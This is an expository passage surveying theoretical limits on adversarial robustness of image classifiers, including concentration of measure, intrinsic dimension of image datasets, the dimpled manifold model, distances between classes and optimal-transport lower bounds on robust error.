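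Gilmer and colleagues found a similar contrast on MNIST with two half-spaces. The first had its boundary perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance. It contained 1% of the digits and was at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. The second had its boundary perpendicular to a direction of low variance. It contained only 0.01% of the digits but was nearly eighty times closer, at an average distance of 0.084.

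Trained networks vary in the same way. On MNIST, an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had an average distance of about 1.3 to the nearest error that an attack could find. For an adversarially trained network with a 1.4% error rate, the estimate was 5.0, though Gilmer and colleagues expect the true distance to be somewhat smaller. Every network they tested on their spheres came close to the greatest distance that its error rate allowed, but the ordinary MNIST network fell far short of it. The error rate therefore does not determine robustness on MNIST as it nearly does on the spheres.

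### The gap between the limits and trained models

The standard comparison in 2019 was the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite its error rate as 12.7% without an attack and 52.96% under L∞ attacks of 8/255. For a fair comparison, they searched for a region similar in size to the 12.7% error rate and found one that grew from 14.2% to 29.2%. Even this loose estimate leaves more than 20 percentage points of adversarial risk unexplained by concentration.

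On MNIST the two figures were close, at 10.7% for Madry's network and 8.3% for the best region. Mahloujifar and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was near the intrinsic limit. Their method can't support that conclusion, because it gives only an upper bound on h, which a better search may lower. Two years later, Prescott and colleagues used half-spaces to lower the 8.3% to 1.75% at the same budget and a similar error rate, so the network was not near the limit set by concentration. For L2 attacks of 1.5 on MNIST, the gap was already wide in 2019, when adversarial risk was 20% for the best network and 2.1% for the best region.

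By 2024, with far more training images and computing power, the best published CIFAR-10 models had improved to a robust accuracy of about 74% at 8/255 and about 85% or more against L2 attacks of 0.5. The limits implied by the best regions at 5% error are 93.7% and 94.2%, respectively. Concentration forces at most about one percentage point of adversarial risk beyond the errors a classifier already makes, so it explains very little of the remaining gap.

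### Error rates close to zero

The most accurate classifiers, which are not trained for robustness, now disagree with the CIFAR-10 test labels on about 0.5% of the pictures, well below an error rate of 5%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that about 0.5% of those labels are themselves wrong, after crowdworkers checked the ones an algorithm had flagged as doubtful.

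When the two rates are this close, the test score no longer determines α. Suppose both are exactly 0.5%. The classifier might be right about every picture, so that every recorded mistake is a labeling error and α on the test set is zero. Or it might agree with every wrong label and get another 0.5% of the pictures wrong, which makes α 1%.

Correcting the labels would help only up to a point. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures, so an error rate of 0.01% amounts to one picture. The search methods run out of data as well, since the 30,000 held-out images that Prescott and colleagues used would contain about three from a region that small. Below that, the Gaussian formula is the only guide. For an L2 budget of 0.5 it gives:

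| Error rate α | Least adversarial risk, independent pixels (s = 0.25) | Least adversarial risk, CIFAR-like correlations (s = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 37% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 28% | 0.61% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 0.13% |
| 0.01% | 4.3% | 0.013% |

With CIFAR-like correlations, the least possible risk stays close to the error rate all the way down.

Accuracy alone has not made real networks robust. Fawzi and colleagues compared two versions of a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The ordinary version had an error rate of 3.9%, and for a quarter of the images an attack could change its answer with a perturbation of at most 0.02% of the typical image norm (the L2 length of the list of pixel values). The adversarially trained version had an error rate of 16%, but the corresponding perturbation was ten times as large, at 0.2%. If the error rate were what limited robustness,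 the more accurate network should have been more robust.

### Limits computed from generative models

The best evidence for a tighter limit comes from generators, networks that turn random Gaussian numbers into pictures. The Gaussian formula applies exactly to the random input, and a bound on how much the generator stretches distances extends the result to the pictures. Unlike a search, this gives an upper limit on robustness, though it applies to generated pictures, not photographs.

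Fawzi and colleagues used a generator that takes 100 random inputs and was trained on CIFAR-10. They calculated that, for any classifier, at least a quarter of the generated pictures are close to a picture with a different prediction, at a distance of no more than 10% of the typical image norm. That L2 distance is roughly 1.4 if the norm uses pixel values from −1 to 1, or 3 if it uses values from 0 to 1. Both are well above the usual budget of 0.5. If the generator stretches small steps in the same proportion as larger ones, between 5% and 10% of pictures are vulnerable at 0.5, which would still allow a robust accuracy of 90% or more.

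The prediction-change limit is stronger than the error-region bound because it starts from a much larger set. To change the prediction for a cat, an attacker can aim for any picture that the classifier does not call a cat, and with ten equally common classes those make up 90% of the distribution. By the Gaussian formula, a step of length 1 in the generator's random input, whose typical length is 10, can change the prediction for at least 89% of pictures, whereas a 5% error region might grow to only 26%. The prediction-change limit also holds as α goes to zero.

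The strength of the limit depends on the generator being smooth across all the classes. As the random input moves gradually from one that produces a cat to one that produces a ship, a smooth generator must produce pictures in between, which are also part of its distribution. Real photographs may not include such pictures. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues formally allows the generator to jump, but large jumps weaken the bound.

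They also prove a version for generators that only approximate the real distribution. It gives an upper bound on the average distance to a changed prediction, and that bound rises by the average distance generated pictures would have to move to match real ones. The bound can be informative about changes of 0.5 only if this added distance is below 0.5, which is hard for any generator to achieve.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, removed the in-between pictures by treating each class as having its own generator. Their theorem expands the error region within each class, so it starts from a small set again and the limits become much weaker. For pictures in ten ImageNet categories, generated and then reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, they assumed an error rate of at least 15% in each class:

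| L2 budget | Upper limit on robust accuracy | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

A classifier with a 15% error rate can't exceed 85% accuracy even without an attack. An attack budget of 3, six times the usual one for images of this size, lowers that limit by only 5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable does not carry over to real images. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which comes from generated images, but their results don't support the inevitability claim.

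The true limits for these generators may be weaker still. To estimate how much a generator stretches distances, Zhang and colleagues tried 2,000 random steps from each of 1,000 starting points and took the largest stretch at each. Random steps in 120 dimensions are unlikely to find the direction of greatest stretch, and the researchers acknowledge that their method gives an underestimate. A larger stretch would bring the limits closer to 85%. On MNIST, a single generator for all ten digits stretched distances by an estimated factor of 27, compared with about 8 to 10 for most of the generators for individual digits. With a factor of 27, the bound of Fawzi and colleagues is vacuous for every L2 budget below 3.

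Zhang and colleagues also ran attacks restricted to pictures the generator can produce. Trained networks withstood these much better than ordinary attacks, and on the ImageNet categories their robustness came much closer to the theoretical limit. The networks may be less robust than they appeared, because such attacks are hard to run well: they must search for an input to the generator that produces a picture close to the original. If the result is right, most adversarial examples for these networks are pictures the generator cannot produce. Those pictures add nothing to the probability of the error region, and concentration of the data does not imply that they exist.

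## The low intrinsic dimension of image datasets

The generator that Fawzi and colleagues studied turns 100 random numbers into a picture with 3,072 pixel values. Its pictures can vary in at most 100 independent ways, so their intrinsic dimension is at most 100. Many researchers think that photographs also have a low intrinsic dimension, because moving the camera or changing the light alters thousands of pixel values together. On standard examples such as the sphere, measure concentrates more strongly as the dimension grows, so it matters a great deal whether the relevant dimension for CIFAR-10 pictures is 3,072 or closer to 26.

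### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

The figure of 26 comes from *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). Their method estimates dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image. For points spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it multiplies the number by 4, and in d dimensions by 2^d. When d is large, almost all the points within a given radius are therefore almost that far away, and an image's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance.

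Let T_j(x) be the L2 distance from picture x to its j-th nearest neighbour. For a dataset of N pictures, the estimate d̂ satisfies

1/d̂ = the average of log( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) over all N pictures x and all j from 1 to k − 1.

If the density of the data is roughly constant within each neighbourhood, the expected value of that average is 1/d. The nearer neighbours are on average about 4% closer than the k-th in 26 dimensions, but only about 0.03% closer in 3,072. The researcher chooses k, and Pope and colleagues report estimates for several values of k because a small k gives noisy estimates and a large one tends to raise them.

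| Dataset | Pixel values | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Nobody knows the true dimension of a photograph dataset, so Pope and colleagues checked the method on artificial pictures. They used BigGAN, an image generator with 128 random inputs, and held all but ten at zero. The resulting set of basenji dog pictures can't have more than ten dimensions, and the estimates settled at around ten. For some other categories, such as coffee, every choice of k gave less than ten. The method may have underestimated the dimension, or the generator may not make full use of all ten inputs for these pictures.

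### Why the estimates are probably too low

In the same check, the estimates become less accurate as the generator gets more free inputs. With 10,000 basenji pictures and k = 20, the estimate was 19 for 16 free inputs, 28 for 32, 32 for 64 and 31 for 128, so it did not distinguish 64 inputs from 128. The estimate of 43 for ImageNet is uncomfortably close to the level at which these estimates stopped rising, about 32, though ImageNet has many more pictures.

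A second test doesn't depend on how many inputs a generator really uses. Pope and colleagues added random noise with a known number of dimensions to CIFAR-10 pictures, so the noisy dataset had at least that many dimensions. The estimates were between 20 and 28 with 256 dimensions of noise, and between 136 and 197 with 2,560. Across all the noise levels tried, the estimates were 9 to 20 times too low.

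The estimates come out too low mainly because the datasets contain too few images. If 50,000 points are scattered evenly through a ball, the distance from the centre to the nearest one is typically about 50,000^(−1/d) of the ball's radius, where d is the dimension. That is 0.4% of the radius in two dimensions, 66% in 26 dimensions and 99% in 1,000 dimensions. A neighbourhood in high dimensions therefore takes in a large part of the dataset, including its edges. Once the search radius extends beyond an edge, it gains neighbours more slowly than the formula predicts, which lowers the estimate.

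The dimension estimates also rely on distances between images that are much larger than an adversarial perturbation. If each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25, two random CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart in L2 distance. A neighbour at a quarter of that distance is still about 5 away, which is ten times the usual perturbation budget of 0.5. The estimates describe how images vary over these larger distances, and the data could have many more dimensions at the scale of an attack.

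Pope and colleagues also tried three other methods on CIFAR-10, which gave widely different estimates of 7, 11 and 96. They preferred their own method because the other three missed the expected value on the ten-input basenji pictures. The methods disagree so much that the exact figures in the table are not very reliable. But even 20 times the CIFAR-10 estimate would be 520, about a sixth of the number of pixel values.

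### The effect on concentration

A sphere shows how much the dimension matters. Give it a radius of 13.9, which is the typical L2 distance between a CIFAR-10 picture and the average picture, again with a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value. Among all regions that cover half of a sphere, a hemisphere expands least. If the surface has d dimensions and radius r, a hemisphere expanded by ε covers a share of about Φ(ε√d / r), much as in the Gaussian formula. With ε = 0.5:

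| Dimension of the sphere | A region of 50% expands to at least | A region of 1% expands to at least |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 57% | 1.6% |
| 260 | 72% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 12% |
| 3,072 | 98% | 37% |

With 3,072 dimensions, an attacker can reach either half of the sphere from nearly any point, but with 26, the same perturbation budget barely takes the attacker beyond the starting region. Even if the true dimension of CIFAR-10 were ten times the estimate, the argument would guarantee adversarial examples for only 4% of inputs to a classifier with a 1% error rate.

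Low dimension has this effect only because the sphere stays large. On a 26-dimensional sphere of radius 1, a hemisphere expanded by 0.5 covers more than 99% of the surface. Expansion depends on the budget relative to the spread of the data in each direction, and it is slower still for photographs because they vary more in some directions than in others. A 5% region of the larger 26-dimensional sphere would grow to about 7%, while Mahloujifar and colleagues measured growth to 5.8% for CIFAR-10.

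### Attacks that leave the data surface

These figures count only errors on inputs that the data distribution can produce, but an attacker can also use other inputs. If the data lie on a surface, a classifier could classify every point on it correctly and still have an adversarial example very close to each one.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) built a theory around this possibility in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. They treat each class as a k-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the n-dimensional space of images. The codimension, n − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. The points within ε of the surface form a tube around it, and this tube has all n dimensions, however few the surface has. Similarly, a sheet of paper is nearly two-dimensional, but the points within a centimetre of it fill a three-dimensional slab. To withstand every attack,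 a classifier must label the whole tube correctly, and almost none of the tube resembles anything in the training set.

Such a classifier exists whenever ε is less than half the class separation, the smallest distance between examples of different classes, because the tubes around the classes then don't touch. It is hard to learn because adversarial training corrects a network only inside a ball of radius ε around each training picture, and in high codimension those balls cover very little of the tube. Suppose the data lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet, with training points on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound then implies that the balls cover at most π/n of the tube's volume, or 0.1% for n = 3,072. The share is so small because most of the tube's volume is near its outer edge, where a point even slightly to one side of a training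 picture is outside that picture's ball.

They tested this with two parallel square sheets a distance of 2 apart, so a classifier can in principle resist any attack smaller than 1. After adversarial training on 450 points with ε = 1, networks still had adversarial examples at distances below 1, and these got closer to the data as the researchers added unused dimensions. Training on 6,498 points helped, but the networks still did worse than a classifier that copied the label of the nearest of the original 450 points. That classifier made no mistakes at any attack size tried.

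Copying the label of the nearest training image is unlikely to work for photographs, because halving the spacing between training points on a 26-dimensional surface takes about 67 million times as many points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report that a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST kept 78% accuracy under L∞ changes of 0.5 that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but those attacks targeted the network. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it. No classifier can have a robust accuracy of 78% against changes of 0.5, because an attacker can turn every digit into the same plain grey square.

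Concentration does apply to directions off the surface if the starting point is a noisy picture. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise to each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the Gaussian formula implies that at least half of the copies are within 0.12 of an error, a quarter of the usual limit on perturbation size. This calculation doesn't depend on the intrinsic dimension of photographs. However, it doesn't guarantee that the clean photograph is near an error, and it doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors under the noise.

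### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer an explanation for why a trained network is so unreliable just off the data surface. They propose that the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, runs very close to the surface and almost parallel to it. They picture all the photographs as lying on one sheet, with cats and bowls of guacamole in different places. In their picture, the boundary runs along the sheet rather than cutting through it between the two groups, and shallow dimples take it just below each group of cats and just above each group of guacamole pictures.

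Training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary starts at random, and the first few passes through the training data pull it towards the sheet, because each correction pushes it towards a misclassified picture. Shamir and colleagues call this clinging. In the slower second phase, the network bends the boundary around individual groups of pictures. Steep changes in the network's output perpendicular to the sheet make this bending easier, because very shallow dimples are then enough to fit the labels. With such steep changes, a tiny perpendicular step also takes a picture across the boundary.

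The model accounts for some features of adversarial examples. The change that makes a network label a cat as guacamole doesn't look green or mushy, because the attacker moves the picture off the sheet rather than towards real pictures of guacamole. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a step perpendicular to the sheet typically changes all the pixel values slightly and looks like faint noise. On this view, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. The boundary then has to turn more sharply, which would explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures.

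Researchers can watch both phases directly only in toy cases, such as a line in a plane or a flat sheet in three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from test pictures to the decision boundary of a ResNet-50 network during training. The distance fell quickly at first, then fluctuated without falling further, as they had predicted. But it was already small before training began, so there was less clinging to observe. They attributed the small initial distance to the high dimension of the space.

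Their comparison of attacks is more convincing. They approximated the data surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture to a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They then ran some attacks that had to stay on this surface and others that had to stay off it. The off-surface attacks needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted ones, while the on-surface attacks needed much larger changes. The on-surface changes also made visual sense. One turned an aeroplane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, and another turned a 7 into a 9 by adding a loop at the top.

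Shamir and colleagues also found that unrestricted attacks are nearly perpendicular to the surface, but this is weaker evidence. If a surface has a tenth as many dimensions as the space around it, about 90% of a random direction's squared length is perpendicular to the surface. The same problem affects Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment with data on two circles. In codimension 500, 93% of attacks were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, but nearly every random direction would be too.

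Another difficulty is that autoencoders compress pictures largely by discarding fine detail, which real photographs contain. These experiments may therefore count some ordinary photographic texture as leaving the surface.

### Directions that training never touches

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, explain exactly why one simple kind of network remains vulnerable to perturbations in directions off the data. The training data lie in a flat subspace. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Training adjusts these weights from random starting values and leaves the second layer fixed.

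Each training step changes a unit's weights by adding or subtracting multiples of training pictures. These pictures all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random initial value, and the network's behavior off the subspace still depends on that value.

The size of the effect follows from the starting weights. Here each weight has a variance of 1/n, and the m hidden units feed into the output with weights of ±1/√m. If the data occupy few of the n dimensions and half the units are active, the steepest slope off the subspace is about 0.7. A perpendicular step of about 1.4 then changes the classification of a picture for which the network's output is 1. If typical inputs have values of around 1, their length is about √n, or 55 for an input of CIFAR-10 size. The step is less than 3% of that length, and the percentage shrinks as n grows. Starting from smaller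 weights or gradually shrinking all the weights during training reduces the slope, so this particular weakness can be partly corrected.

MNIST has directions of this kind. If a border pixel is black (zero) in every training digit, training never adjusts the first-layer weights attached to it. An attacker who brightens that pixel therefore affects the network's output through weights that still have their random initial values. No pixel is constant across a collection of photographs, but photographs vary very little in some directions, and ordinary training may adjust the weights there only slightly. A low intrinsic dimension thus weakens the impossibility theorems without making trained networks robust.

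### Density estimates for photographs

The accounts above treat photographs as lying on or near a surface whose dimension is low and the same everywhere. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) challenge that view in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They trained a network to estimate the probability density at any image by learning how to remove noise from images and how the density changes as the noise gets stronger. Their main analysis uses greyscale ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, so n is 4,096. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly identical densities. This suggests that the estimates are stable, but Guth and colleagues have no proof that they are accurate, since both networks could share the same bias.

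The average log density at a test image corresponds to a density about 10^4,670 times that of the uniform distribution. Photographs therefore fill a tiny part of the cube, and at least one ImageNet class must have an upper bound on density, U, at least that large. Shafahi et al.'s theorem becomes vacuous once U reaches 10^138, even for a perturbation budget of 10 and regardless of the number of pixels.

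Across 50,000 test pictures, the highest probability density was about 10^14,000 times the lowest. Pictures of small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and dense textures had the lowest. Textured pictures are still common because there are so many more possible ones that their number almost exactly offsets the low density of each. By contrast, most samples from any Gaussian distribution have nearly the same log density, even if the pixels are strongly correlated. Judging by the curve that Guth and colleagues fitted, the spread of log densities for photographs is about 80 times wider than for a Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions.

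Guth and colleagues describe this as a lack of concentration of measure, by which they mean that typical images don't have nearly equal log densities. The theorems about adversarial examples depend on how sets expand, and neither property implies the other. Data spread evenly over two distant clumps have the same density everywhere, but an error region in one clump can't expand into the other. If all the data fit into a ball narrower than the perturbation budget, any error region expands to cover all the data, however uneven the density. The density estimates are good evidence that natural images don't resemble the Gaussian examples in textbooks, but they don't show that error regions in natural images expand slowly. The direct evidence for that still comes from the searches by Mahloujifar and colleagues and by Prescott and colleagues.

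Guth and colleagues also measured dimension separately for each picture by adding noise of a known strength and having the network remove as much of it as possible. A good denoiser can remove noise that pushes a picture off the data surface, because the result no longer looks like a photograph, but it can't remove noise that turns one plausible photograph into another. The remaining squared error, divided by the noise variance per pixel, therefore gives the number of dimensions in which the data vary around that picture, at the scale of the noise.

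Over a wide range of noise levels, the local dimension varied from close to zero for some pictures to nearly the full 4,096 for others. Those noise levels include a total L2 length of 0.5, or about two brightness steps per pixel. So at roughly the scale of an attack, the local dimension ranges from a few for plain pictures to thousands for densely textured ones. A single figure, such as 43 for ImageNet, does not show this variation. The nearest-neighbour estimates are also probably too low, while an imperfect denoiser leaves extra error that tends to make the dimension look too high.

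This creates difficulties for both sides. If a textured photograph has a nearly full-dimensional neighbourhood, few directions lead off the surface there, so the dimpled manifold model, which relies on those directions, can explain less. High local dimension also lets concentration apply within the neighbourhood, so if errors filled a substantial fraction of it, almost every point in it would be close to an error. But a classifier need not make errors there, and high dimension around one picture doesn't connect it to pictures of another class.

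The density estimates are mixed evidence for that connection. Fading a picture to plain grey keeps its density high, so a path of high-density images joins any two photographs through grey. But when Guth and colleagues blended two pictures of medium or high density directly, the density dropped sharply even for a slight mixture. This supports the doubt about smooth generators, whose in-between pictures may not occur among real photographs. Blending two dense textures raised the density slightly, because the result was another texture with a little less contrast.

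Guth and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, but their method could supply the dimensions needed to test whether codimension is a main cause of adversarial examples. If it is, classifiers should be easier to fool on plain images than on densely textured ones under the same limit on perturbation size, provided that both are equally far from other classes. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) has since extended the method to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, which might let researchers examine the directions that attacks use.

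## Distances between classes in image datasets

Neither the dimension nor the density of image data determines how close a photograph of a cat is to a photograph of something else. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in four datasets and concluded that image classifiers could in principle be both accurate and robust.

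### The measured gaps

For each training picture, and then for each test picture, Yang and colleagues found the L∞ distance to the nearest training picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances. Its last column comes from a control in which they assigned the labels at random. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from nine broad ImageNet categories.

| Dataset | Budget (ε) | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Within the training set, random labels |
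|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the real labels, every distance between classes is more than twice the perturbation budget. This also holds at the usual budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet, which are larger than the ones Yang and colleagues used.

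These figures exclude three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples, including a picture that appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. For Restricted ImageNet, they exclude three pictures that appear both as a cat and as a dog, plus two very noisy ones. With these pictures included, the smallest distance between classes would be zero in both datasets.

Two images are far apart in L∞ distance if they differ greatly in even one pixel value. The closest differently labelled pair in CIFAR-10 is 0.212 apart, so at least one of the 3,072 pixel values differs by 54 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Most pairs of distinct photographs differ that much somewhere, including two photographs of dogs. In the control with random labels, the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training picture to the nearest one with a different label was 0.476, compared with 0.479 with the real labels. The distances between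 classes therefore mostly reflect how far apart any two photographs are, though the smallest distances shrink when the labels are random.

### Why a gap is enough

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed with their tubes that a robust classifier exists whenever the perturbation budget is less than half the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues describe one explicitly in Theorem 4.2. If any two possible pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each point to the class of the nearest possible picture is perfectly accurate, and no change smaller than r can fool it.

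The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Let x be a cat picture and x′ the attacker's version, less than r away. Then x′ is less than r from the cat class, because x belongs to it. If x′ were also within r of some dog picture z, then x and z would be less than 2r apart, which contradicts the assumption. So the nearest class to x′ is still "cat".

The classifier doesn't need an especially jagged boundary either, because its score for each class is the distance to that class divided by r, which changes by at most 1/r for each unit the input moves.

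If a gap separates the classes, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. The error-region theorems don't constrain a classifier that makes no errors. A gap would also rule out several of the distributions studied in 2018 as models of photographs, because the Gaussian, the uniform cube and a smooth generator without jumps leave no empty space between classes.

### A distribution with a forced trade-off

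In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task where no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is tiny.

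With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so that the average gives the right label less than 1% of the time.

Other classifiers do better under attack only by giving up accuracy on ordinary inputs. When an input whose correct label is +1 is attacked, its weak features point to −1, but its strong feature still equals +1 in 95% of cases. To get these cases right, the classifier must follow the strong feature. But some ordinary −1 inputs have a misleading strong feature and look exactly the same, so the classifier gets them wrong. The features conflict in this way in 95% of attacked inputs and 5% of ordinary ones, so each percentage point of error on ordinary inputs allows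 at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution has no gap between its classes. The strong feature is sometimes wrong and a Gaussian feature can take any value, so the same input can come from either class. They add that the result requires a perturbation budget of at least 2η, the distance between the class averages in each weak feature, whereas the budgets usually used for images are well below half the measured gap between classes.

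The first point is correct, so the example doesn't prove a trade-off for every dataset. The second point compares 2η, a distance between averages, with the table's distances between individual pictures, which are a different quantity. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the constructed distribution, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the attacker's budget. The constructed data would therefore look extremely well separated under the test that Yang and colleagues applied to photographs.

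### The lowest possible robust error

Class separation gives the budget at which the guarantee of Theorem 4.2 ends, but not how many errors a larger budget forces. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) showed how to calculate that number for two classes.

If a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are at most 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each picture by up to ε can turn both into the picture halfway between them. A classifier gives that picture only one label, so it must be wrong about at least one of the originals. Let m be the largest number of such pairs that can be formed from 2,000 pictures of each class without using any picture twice. Each pair produces at least one error, so any classifier mislabels at least m of the 4,000 pictures under attack.

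Some classifier also achieves this minimum. By a classical theorem on matchings, removing some set of m pictures leaves no close pairs. The remaining cats and horses are more than 2ε apart, so assigning each point to the class of the nearest remaining picture classifies all of them robustly. The lowest possible robust error on the sample is therefore exactly m/4,000.

For a whole distribution, pairing becomes an optimal transport problem, which is to move one class's distribution onto the other's while moving as little probability as possible farther than 2ε. If the two classes are equally likely and C is the smallest fraction of probability that must move farther than 2ε, the lowest possible robust error is (1 − C)/2. Unlike concentration bounds, this bound doesn't depend on a classifier's ordinary error rate, so it also applies to classifiers that make no ordinary errors.

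*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to more classes, where considering only pairs of pictures is no longer enough. Suppose three pictures from different classes are each within 2ε of the other two. If the attacker can move all three to a single point, a classifier can be right about them only a third of the time on average. If the attacker can bring only two together at a time, a randomized classifier can be right half the time. Dai and colleagues therefore give each picture a probability of being classified correctly under attack, and require these probabilities to add up to at most 1 in any group that the attacker can move to one point. A linear program then finds the highest possible average. In practice the larger groups hardly matter. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 3, adding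 three million groups of three and ten million groups of four did not change the result.

The table lists the perturbation sizes at which the lowest possible error rises above zero. Two of the L∞ figures come from Bhagoji and colleagues, who used classes 3 and 7 with 2,000 training images each. The other two are half the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured between training images from different classes, because at that size the closest two images can be perturbed into the same image.

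| Dataset | Distance | Usual budget | Pictures | Lowest possible error rises above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 | two classes, 4,000 pictures | at 0.5 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 | full training set | at about 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.031 | two classes, 4,000 pictures | after 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.031 | full training set | at about 0.106 |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.5 to 2 | full training set | at or below 2 |
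| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | full training set | at or below 3 |

The figures for L2 budgets are less exact. Dai and colleagues state that the minimum is zero on MNIST at budgets of 1.52 and 2.0, and on CIFAR-10 at 1.0 and 2.0. But they also report a minimum of 0.45% at 2.0 for the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone, so at least one of those zeros must be rounded. For these three digits, the minimum rises to 2.6% at 2.5 and 11% at 3.

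The few contradictory labels that Yang and colleagues set aside barely affect this measure. Even if each of the three SVHN examples caused an error, the minimum would rise by only 0.004%.

Trained networks are far from these minimums. Among models with mathematically proven robustness, the best on CIFAR-10 had a robust error of 60% at an L2 budget of 1, where Dai and colleagues put the minimum at zero. Such models usually score worse than those tested only by attacks. On a simpler problem, with 1,000 pictures each of planes, birds and ships, adversarial training couldn't get the error much below 60% even on the training pictures, at a budget where the minimum was close to zero and guessing would give 67%. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, extended the calculation to the loss that networks usually minimise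 in training and again found a gap at larger budgets.

Distance between classes doesn't predict which dataset is harder to defend. The average L2 distance from an image to the nearest image of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9 for the CIFAR-10 classes and between 4.3 and 7.1 for the MNIST digits, which would suggest that CIFAR-10 is easier to defend. But in the two-class experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues, adversarial training stopped working at an L2 budget of about 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on MNIST.

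### From a sample to the distribution

Theorem 4.2 requires a gap between classes across all the pictures that could occur, whereas the measurements cover tens or hundreds of thousands of pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare if they exist at all, since the test sets contain none, and that high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should therefore still be possible.

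The distribution constructed by Tsipras and colleagues is a counterexample to that inference. Close pairs are so rare in it that a sample of 50,000 would almost certainly contain none. The matching method would therefore put the lowest possible robust error at zero. The true value is 5%, and any classifier that achieves it is barely more accurate on ordinary inputs than the strong feature alone. Sampled inputs are far apart because their random noise differs, but an attacker only has to shift an input until it looks typical of the other class, not reproduce another input's noise. Differences in grain, lighting and exact framing could keep photographs apart in the same way.

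The random-label control points to the same problem. When CIFAR-10 training images are given random labels, images with different labels are still at least 0.125 apart, twice the distance Theorem 4.2 requires at the usual perturbation budget. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for that training set too, although nobody could predict random labels for new images.

The smallest distances between classes also shrink as a dataset grows. Dai and colleagues calculated the minimum error for their three digits with 1,000 images per class and again with the full training set, which has about six times as many. The minimum rose from 0.20% to 0.45% at an L2 budget of 2, and from 8.8% to 11% at a budget of 3.

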